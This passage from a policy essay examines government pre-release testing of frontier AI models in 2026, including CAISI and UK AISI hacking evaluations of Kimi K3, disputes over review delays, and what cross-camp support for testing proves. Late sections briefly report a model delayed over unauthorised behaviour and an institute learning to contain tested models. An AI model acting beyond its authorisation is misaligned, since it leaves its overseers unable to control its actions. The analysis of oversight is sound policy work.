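The plan kept two jobs that Lutnick had given CAISI: testing American models with their developers and examining adversaries' AI systems. The centre was to search the rival systems for back doors (hidden ways in for an outsider) and foreign influence, and track how many people were adopting those systems. CAISI needs the developers' consent to test American models, but it can examine a rival's model without consent as long as the rival sells access to it or publishes the weights. The plan puts both jobs in its chapter on international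 diplomacy and security, so it evidently treats testing as part of the competition with China.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, offered a broader plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They treat AI as a technology like nuclear weapons and propose three kinds of policy:

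- Deterrence would rest on the threat of sabotage. If one state made a reckless bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would wreck the project with cyber-attacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres.
- Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips, stolen weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists and small hostile states.
- Competitiveness would mean adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home.

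Their framework needs test results, although testing is not central to it. A government can't tell which models' weights most need protection from theft, or whether a company's safeguards would stop a bioterrorist, until someone has tested the models. Tests help less with deterrence, which depends on knowing about a rival's secret projects.

Hendrycks and his co-authors fit the national-lead camp only loosely. They want a strong America, but they warn that an attempt at sole dominance would invite attack, and the paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats their proposal as an alternative to racing. Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable American lead, while they think pursuing too large a lead is dangerous. Under both views, a government has to know how large the lead is.

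### The test of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability, and CAISI published their preliminary results on 23 July (CAISI, 2026).

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets in turning 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages into working attacks. At the most serious stage, the attacker can run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June.

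The other test was "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had finished it six and seven times.

The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. They warned that the range had no active defenders and contained a planted attack path, and that they could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted.

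For advocates of a national lead, this is close to ideal. Within a week of the launch, two allied governments had measured a Chinese model against its American rivals on the same tasks and told the public how it compared. But the result had no effect on the release, so the test could only help defenders. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* noted that Moonshot later published the weights as planned.

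CAISI published this assessment weeks after officials had reportedly told it to pause its public reports on AI models, so the pause evidently allowed exceptions. An administration that wants to show America ahead has much more reason to publish a Chinese model's poor test results than an American product's faults.

### Sacks and the officials

National-lead advocates agree about testing Chinese models. They disagree about American ones, because testing those can delay their release.

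David Sacks made the objection publicly in June, after the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he pointed out that a year earlier Trump had described AI as a global race that America would win by being "pro-innovation", and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." When Kimi K3 came out in July and matched the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark, Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," in a post quoted in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. His point was that other countries would not follow American rules if America slowed itself down.

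Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that AI had advanced quickly because developers kept overtaking one another, and that a queue for government review interrupts that competition. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, was more concerned about unpredictability than about review itself. He supported clear regulation but found it "hard to build when there's a moving target."

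Officials defended the reviews on security grounds. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that when CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, officials wanted to understand what powerful models meant for security before they reached the market. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* attributed the policy change to Anthropic's Mythos, and also to public concern and Sacks's departure from the White House.

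Good evidence supports the officials' worry. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about thirty targets in late 2025, automating most of the operation with a commercially available model. An American release can therefore give China's hackers a new tool on the same day that it helps American business, a risk that Sacks's argument leaves out.

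The officials were less convincing when they denied delaying anything. One told reporters that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. By then the government had frozen two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had limited a launch at the government's request. The Next Web, relaying CNBC's reporting, described a new clearinghouse for software weaknesses, called Gold Eagle, through which the White House would also approve the companies' lists of early-access partners.

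A third group of the president's allies wanted much more government control. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that in May Steve Bannon, who worked in the White House in Trump's first term, and more than 60 other supporters asked Trump to have AI models vetted before release. Bannon had been warning for over a year about job losses, which tests of hacking skill would not measure. Axios found that even officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea that the government should approve models. Days earlier, officials had walked back talk of an "FDA for AI" after remarks by Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

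Trump did not fully side with anyone. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), an AFP story, quotes him as wanting to be careful "in both ways" and not to restrict the companies so much that America would "come in second to China".

### How close the Chinese models are

Sacks's argument gets stronger as the American lead shrinks, because a short delay could erase a small lead. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cyber security. The governments' tests in July did not support that finding.

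UK AISI published its own estimate that month, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs on "The Last Ones". For each Chinese model, it then looked for the older American model that performed about as well.

| Chinese model | Test | American model with a similar result | Gap between releases |
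|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The institute concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 fits the newer range. It averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", and Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged 16 in UK AISI's April report.

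These figures are for hacking only, and UK AISI thinks they slightly understate the open models' abilities because its staff made no special effort to draw them out. They also cover only models that outsiders can use. The British and American governments cannot run these tests on a model that a Chinese developer keeps private.

The claim that China had caught up may still be right in one practical sense. The governments compared American models without safeguards to Chinese models whose safeguards barely worked. A criminal who buys access to an American model gets it with the safeguards on, so a weaker Chinese model that refuses nothing could be more useful to them.

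A 30-day review, the longest the June order allows, would use up between a seventh and a quarter of a lead of four to seven months. The delay wouldn't build up with each release, though, because a company can work on its next model while the government examines the last one. If it finished a model every three months and each one waited 30 days, its customers would always be a month behind where they would have been. The delay would grow only if the wait held up development itself, for example by cutting off the revenue that pays for it.

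These figures make an open-ended intervention harder to defend than a fixed review. When the Commerce Department froze Fable 5 and Mythos 5, nobody outside the government knew whether the freeze would last a week or half a year. It lasted a few weeks. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the department had lifted its export controls but kept the power to withdraw access again.

Sacks has a stronger argument about customers than about capability. Use of Chinese open models had risen sharply by June on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. RUSI expects countries that lose access to American models to turn to open ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Action Plan raises the same concern, calling a failure to meet the world's demand for American AI an "unforced error" in the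 same chapter that assigns CAISI its tests.

But Axios linked the rise on OpenRouter to customers' efforts to cut costs, and the price gap is too large for abolishing every government review to close. A full run on "The Last Ones" cost UK AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The same lag is the best argument for testing, because it gives defenders time to prepare. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat Zero Energy, the hardest of UK AISI's simulated networks, in autumn 2026. If Chinese developers stay four to seven months behind, then sometime in the first half of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can beat it too. Defenders who heard about the result in December have until then. UK AISI is unsure whether the gap will hold, and it warned in July that its figures did not predict whether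 open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

### The exemption for open-weight models

On 4 August the White House met the leading developers to settle how reviews under the June order would work. Officials told them that the government would review only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to three people cited in Giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. The administration has not published the framework, so the exemption for other models is known only from such accounts.

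It leaves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google facing review, while Meta and Nvidia can publish the weights of their open models without review. AFP suggested that the likely motive was competition with China, whose best-known developers give their models away. If the world is going to build on free models, national-lead advocates would rather it built on American ones, and the Action Plan has a section on encouraging them.

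There is also an argument that open models need less scrutiny. The best of them trail the best closed models, so testers would probably already know about anything they found in one. And an American review could not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

The first of these arguments fails because the order covers only models that the director of the NSA judges good enough at hacking, so a mediocre open model would escape the 30-day review without any exemption. The exemption matters only for an American open model that scores above the threshold, which is the kind a government would most want to see before release. A late test of a closed model can still lead to a fix, as OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent showed. Nobody can patch or recall published weights, so the only useful test of an open model is one done before release.

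The exemption also undermines the officials' reply to Sacks. They justify delaying American companies by citing the danger that hackers will get a powerful model. If a hacker can get a comparable model free from Meta or Nvidia, with no review, delaying OpenAI adds little safety. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, complained that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. He wanted a predictable process set by statute instead.

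A review of American open models would not have stopped Kimi K3. With Chinese models, the governments can only act quickly. They had a short time to do so in July because Moonshot offered the model as a service before it published the weights.

### American testers first

In September the camp's two aims, learning about danger and staying ahead, conflicted over the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Jones (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

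Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. In its announcement, Anthropic had promised to work with the government to widen access to international partners "as quickly as possible".

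A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and the developers were American companies. The official also described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". But in June, UK AISI had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, which is hard to reconcile with that description unless the policy had always let Britain test second.

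The security reason deserves some weight. Testers often receive a model with its safeguards off, and a model in that state might find holes in American government networks. Each extra organisation that holds it is another place it could leak from. Letting the Americans go first would also do Britain little harm if there were always time for a second test. But the June order allows American agencies up to 30 days, and if a company launches when they finish, its British testers have no time to test the model before release. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly, the request covered those models too.

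Testing as a shared safety measure works best when more people do it. If a British expert finds a jailbreak and tells the developer, the fix protects Americans too. The British and American governments accepted this reasoning in 2024, when their institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's announcement. But if early access is a national asset, it loses value with each partner who gets it, and an ally's access becomes something to grant, delay or trade. Axios described the administration as using frontier models this way, as a new means of influencing its allies.

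The request was probably a mistake even if only the American lead matters. CAISI has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The comparison with Kimi K3 relied on a British cyber range and needed results from the American models as well as the Chinese one. If UK AISI can't run new American models, it can't measure how far behind the Chinese ones are. RUSI warned, months before this request, that American gatekeeping would push Europe towards building its own models. In Britain, a group that includes the arms company BAE Systems had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model.

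The administration reversed its position 17 days after Politico's story. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI their models before release, after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). By then, at least 32 days had passed since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British tests. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about the reversal (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

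UK AISI used the new permission to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. But the White House had withdrawn access through an informal request and restored it just as informally, and it could withdraw access again for the next model.

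## What broad support shows and what it does not

Members of all three camps support some government testing, though it is hard to say how many pause advocates do. Agreement among camps that disagree about so much else in AI safety does not by itself show that testing is a good policy, that it is enough, or that the camps agree on more than they admit. Each of these conclusions needs an extra premise, and some of these premises are much weaker than others.

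### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing why

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked how judges who disagree about basic values manage to decide cases together. He answered that they reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on a result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper reasons. People do the same outside the courts. Three people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one out of a duty to nature, another because species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

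The United States Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for punishing federal crimes, is one of Sunstein's main examples. Some people urged its seven members to match each punishment to the seriousness of the crime, but the members disagreed about how to rank crimes. Others wanted sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to crime rates. So the members gave up on theory and based the guidelines mainly on the sentences judges had typically handed down.

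People can also agree on a general principle but not on how it applies, as when they accept racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Or they can agree only on a mid-level rule, without agreeing on the theory behind it or on what it requires.

Agreement on government testing is closer to agreement on a mid-level rule than on a particular practice, as with the law on endangered species. The camps disagree about why governments should test models, and also about which models to test, who should see the results and what should follow from a bad one. Sunstein notes that legislators often create agencies this way, by agreeing that regulation must be "reasonable" or leave "a margin of safety" and letting officials work out the rest. Trump's June order similarly left the director of the NSA to decide which models it covers.

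Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They addressed a different dispute, between researchers who worry about present harms such as biased algorithms and researchers who worry about much more capable future systems. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies when their disagreement is hard to resolve and the practical need is urgent. Both conditions plausibly hold for the three camps.

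Stix and Maas also warned that a careless agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", instead of a definite policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They considered this the worst outcome, because people stop arguing about the principle but get no policy. "Governments should test frontier models before release" is more definite than their example of a principle but much less definite than their example of a policy.

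### Whether the agreement would survive a change of power

The American philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). In an overlapping consensus, people with opposed religions and philosophies all affirm the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement like a treaty between two rival states, which each side keeps only while it benefits from doing so. The test is whether a group would keep supporting the arrangement if it became powerful enough to do without it. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test on religious toleration, since both believed that a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy.

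Rawls's citizens share abstract principles but may disagree about particular policies, while Sunstein's judges agree on who wins the case but disagree about the principles. Sunstein's idea fits government testing better because the camps have no shared view of how to govern AI that would imply testing. Rawls was also writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, whereas testing is only a tool.

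Rawls's question of whether an agreement would survive a shift in power is still useful here. A conditional-scaling researcher who could write the law would probably make certain test results trigger certain duties. A pause advocate would probably impose a moratorium and use tests to help enforce it. People close to the national-lead view have held power in Washington since January 2025. They kept the testing centre, but they stopped most of its public reports and for a time kept new models from British testers. Testing therefore survived a change of power, but on different terms. On the terms, the camps have something closer to a treaty, which each would probably change if it gained power.

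### From broad support to a good measure

The argument that testing must be good has two premises: all three camps support it, and they would be unlikely to do so if it were not good. "Good" here means appreciably better than having no government testing.

The first premise holds only in part, because there is good evidence of support from only two camps, and only for voluntary testing.

A calculation helps with the second premise. Suppose that the three camps decide independently and that each would back a good measure with probability 0.9. All three would then back it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. If the measure were weak but placed almost no burden on the camps, each might still back it with probability 0.8, and all three would do so with probability 0.512. Their joint support therefore favours "good" over "weak" by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.729 ÷ 0.512). Someone who started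 at even odds should move to about 59% confidence that the measure is good.

The camps will be more selective if backing the measure means giving up something they care about. If each would back a weak measure on those terms with probability 0.3, all three would back it with probability 0.027, and their joint support would favour "good" by 27 to 1. The person who started at even odds should then be about 96% sure that the measure is good.

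The probabilities are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Support is evidence that a measure is good only to the extent that its supporters would have rejected a bad one.

Developers and advocates of a national lead in AI give up little by supporting voluntary testing. Developers can launch on schedule whatever the testers find, and national-lead advocates get early warning without slowing anyone down. Pause advocates may have more to lose. If Gabriel Alfour is right that testing makes the AI race look safe, supporting a weak scheme undermines their effort to stop the race. Alfour refuses to support one for that reason.

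The actual record is also weaker than the example. With documented support from only two camps, the ratio falls to 0.81 divided by 0.64, or about 1.3 to 1. If Alfour spoke for the whole pause camp, two camps would support testing and one would oppose it, and the same numbers would favour "weak" by about 1.6 to 1. Alfour does not speak for the whole camp, since MIRI's researchers want testing to continue. But which side the evidence favours depends on how one counts a handful of people, so it cannot be strong evidence for either.

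The same problem is more severe for voters' support. Respondents give up nothing by answering a poll, and few would notice any loss if a model came out a month late.

Joint support for a binding test would mean far more, because people whose products the test could delay and people who fear losing to China would be backing it despite those risks. Nobody has shown that such support exists.

### When the camps rely on the same evidence

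The calculation assumed that the camps form their opinions independently. If they all rely on one source, the second and third opinions add very little evidence.

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, the standard result about separate judgements, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the votes are independent given the truth. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that real jurors all watch the same trial. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it could mislead every juror at once. They proved that, as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, so even a unanimous verdict from a very large jury may leave reasonable doubt.

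In the simplest case, all three camps read the same report and believe it. Suppose the report is favourable with probability 0.9 if the measure is good and 0.3 if it is weak and costly. The camps' joint support then favours "good" by 3 to 1, the same as a single camp's support would. Ten camps judging separately, each as reliable as the report, would give odds of about 59,000 to 1, but ten camps reading the same report would still give 3 to 1.

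The real situation is probably mixed. Let *s* be the chance that all three camps follow the same source, and *p* the probability that any one camp backs the measure. The chance that all three back it is then *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *p*³, which gives these odds in favour of "good":

| Chance that the camps share a source | Against a weak, cheap measure | Against a weak, costly measure |
|---|---|---|
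| 0% | 1.4 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.4 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 100% | 1.1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The drop in the last column is steep at the start. A one-in-ten chance of a shared source halves the strength of the evidence.

There is good reason to suspect that supporters of government testing share some of the same errors. Most of what outsiders know about whether testing works comes from the testers and the companies they test. If those accounts are too favorable, they make testing look better than it is to everyone. Many of the specialists also know one another.

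Agreement can still add something when opinions depend on one another. *When experts disagree* (Coady 2007) argues this and gives a qualified defence of counting how many experts are on each side. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) distinguishes four meanings of "independent" and shows that the right one depends on, among other things, what evidence people have in common.

People who want to pause AI development and people who want their country to lead it tend to distrust each other's experts. When both groups cite UK AISI's figures on models' hacking ability, each has presumably considered whether to trust the institute and decided to. That is some evidence that the figures are sound. It is much weaker evidence that testing makes anyone safer, because an accurate score may not change what a model's developer does.

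The argument's weakness fits Sunstein's warning that an agreement of this sort "is no guarantee of a good outcome". Everyone may agree on the meaning of a rule that bans people under twenty from working, but it would still be a bad rule. Sunstein added that the Sentencing Commission may have copied past ignorance and prejudice by copying past practice.

Testing has led developers to repair real flaws and given defenders months of warning. These benefits are a better argument for testing than its broad support, because they would count in its favour even if only one camp supported it.

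### From a good measure to a sufficient one

Broad support for testing does not show that testing is enough. That conclusion assumes that at least one camp would refuse to back a measure that fell short, which is false. MIRI's researchers, METR and Liam Byrne's committee all value testing and say that more is needed.

Broad support for a testing policy may even be slight evidence that the policy is insufficient. Suppose each camp has a strictest version of testing that it would accept. Everyone can support any version up to the lowest of these limits, but anything stricter will lose somebody. The least willing camp sets the limit, however dangerous the models are. If national-lead advocates will accept a review of at most 30 days, then 30 days is the longest review that all the camps can support, whether testers need ten days to find a dangerous ability or ninety. This is probably why the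 2024 letter to Congress, which OpenAI and safety groups both signed, asked only for a voluntary institute.

Suppose a law required government testers to examine every frontier model, with full access and as much time as they wanted, but kept the results secret and barred anyone from acting on them. The developer could not repair a flaw, officials could not warn hospitals, ministers could not delay a launch, and campaigners could not quote the scores. Almost nobody would support this law, even though the testing would be better than any government does now, because nobody could use the results.

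Each camp supports testing because of what people could do with the results, but the camps want different things done. The companies and many of the researchers close to them have a reason to support testing if developers may fix the problems that testers find. Those who want the United States to keep its lead in AI would get most of what they want if officials could warn defenders and compare American models with Chinese ones. Neither use would matter much to advocates of a pause. Some of them would support testing if campaigners could publicise alarming results, and more would if a bad result could halt the work. Whether testing is enough depends on the response to a bad result, and the camps have not agreed on one.

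Existing arrangements fall between this hypothetical law and a binding test, because people may act on the results but don't have to. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent after a bad result, but it launched GPT-6.2 Astra despite another bad result.

### What the summer of 2026 can show

Until June 2026, government testing placed almost no burden on its supporters. Government review then began to delay products, which suggests that support from then on should be more informative.

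The delays were short. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) gave the general release date as 9 July, about two weeks later. Two Anthropic models were unavailable for a few weeks.

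The national-lead camp split over the delays, which David Sacks opposed and officials defended. This is good evidence that their earlier agreement did not extend to delays. Both had wanted America to understand its rivals' models, but anyone who therefore counted them as one pro-testing coalition would have wrongly predicted how they acted a month later.

The episode is much weaker evidence about binding tests, because the delays came from export controls in Anthropic's case and a White House request in OpenAI's, not from the testing agreements. Neither company had failed a published test.

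Critics may therefore have had different objections. A binding test with a published threshold might suit Mark Pincus, who asked for clear rules, but Sacks's complaint about lost time would apply to any review that delayed a launch. The events of the summer don't show how many critics would agree with each man, because nobody offered them a binding test.

When officials decided that a model was too risky to sell freely, the testing agreements gave them no way to act, so they used trade law and made a private request. The administration evidently did not think that testing alone gave it enough control.

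On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns among its own researchers. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic also put off its newest model, by six weeks, to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said that the wait could be longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

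Anthropic's delay is about three times as long as the one the White House obtained from OpenAI in June. In both of the later cases, a company's own assessment led it to delay a launch, which no government test is known to have done. The assessments had this effect because the people who made them worked for the people who set the launch date. Outside pressure may also have helped, since OpenAI made its announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. But a company that can choose to delay a launch can also decide for itself that it has met the standard.

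### From a shared measure to a shared programme

The last conclusion, that the camps agree on more than testing, assumes that people who want the same measure want it for similar reasons and will want similar things next. That is often untrue, which is why Sunstein's idea exists. The three supporters of the endangered species law would disagree about a beetle that had no use in medicine and no effect on its ecosystem. Only the person who feels a duty to nature would still want to save it.

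Supporters of testing could disagree in similar ways over AI. If a new model were extremely capable and its safeguards passed every test, a conditional-scaling researcher would let the company release it. A pause advocate would object to its having been built at all and would not accept the test results as proof that it was safe. If a developer kept its strongest model for its own research and never sold it, pause advocates would consider that the most dangerous case of all, while an official worried mainly about what hackers can buy might consider the problem solved. If testers found that a Chinese model had overtaken every American one, some national-lead advocates would want to suspend American reviews, while the other two camps would want more of them.

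Similar conflicts have already arisen over the exemption for open-weight models and over whether British testers could see new American ones.

Stix and Maas warned that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties never examine their underlying disagreement and so cannot say in advance which question will break the agreement. A partial remedy is to ask the camps about hard cases before they arise. A survey that asked about a well-behaved but very capable model, a model that is not sold, and a Chinese lead in AI would reveal far more about a shared programme than one that asked again whether governments should test models.

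The camps also agree on some things beyond testing. MIRI's researchers, METR, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors all want developers to protect model weights from thieves. Their writing on security shows this agreement, which their support for testing would not have revealed.

### The case for breadth

Broad support has practical value even though it is weak evidence. Supporters of testing can reasonably claim that it keeps an institution running when the government changes, and that an institution that lasts builds skills that stricter rules would need.

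The British and American testing institutes have both survived a change of government. A Conservative government founded the British institute and a Labour government kept it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the American institute that had grown out of the order survived and signed up more developers. An institute that only pause advocates or only Democrats wanted would have been much easier to close. Broad support may not be the whole explanation, because the American institute is also cheap and useful against China.

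Sunstein's account may explain why breadth has this effect. When a decision does not rest on anybody's grand theory, the people on the losing side "lose a decision, but not the world". A senator who wants AI to develop as fast as possible can vote to fund a testing centre without conceding that AI threatens humanity. Such agreements also leave room for people to change their minds as facts come in, which is useful in AI because the facts change every few months.

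The skills are harder to measure, but UK AISI's staff have clearly learned how to build cyber ranges, how to mark open-ended answers and, since their July 2026 accident, how to contain the models they test. If a parliament passed a veto over model releases tomorrow, it would need people with these skills and could not train them in a month. Without an existing institute, the first binding tests would probably be bad, and developers would have good grounds for contesting the results.

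Stix and Maas make a related argument, that policymakers listen more readily to experts who agree. Among other examples, they cite the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists largely agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The comparison is also a reason for caution, because the scientists agreed about what governments should do, while the three camps have so far agreed mainly about what governments should find out.

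A shallow agreement can deepen. The Catholics in Rawls's sixteenth-century example would have accepted toleration only as a truce, but their church later defended it as a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* quotes the Second Vatican Council's declaration in the 1960s that everyone has a right to religious freedom, based on the dignity of the human person. National-lead advocates who accept testing today for the sake of early warning might likewise come to value it as a check on the companies, especially if an American model causes serious harm. But the Catholic change took four centuries, which is discouraging for anyone who expects much more capable systems within a few years.

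Broad agreement also has drawbacks. Stix and Maas call this kind of agreement a stopgap, and they worry that settling early on one policy can cut short the debate that would have led to a better one. Alfour similarly complains that testing draws effort away from legislation.

An institution can also survive by giving up features that led people to support it. The American centre still tests models, which is mainly what advocates of a national lead in AI need from it. But most of its findings no longer reach the public, so researchers who favour conditional scaling cannot use them to check developers' promises, and advocates of a pause cannot cite them.
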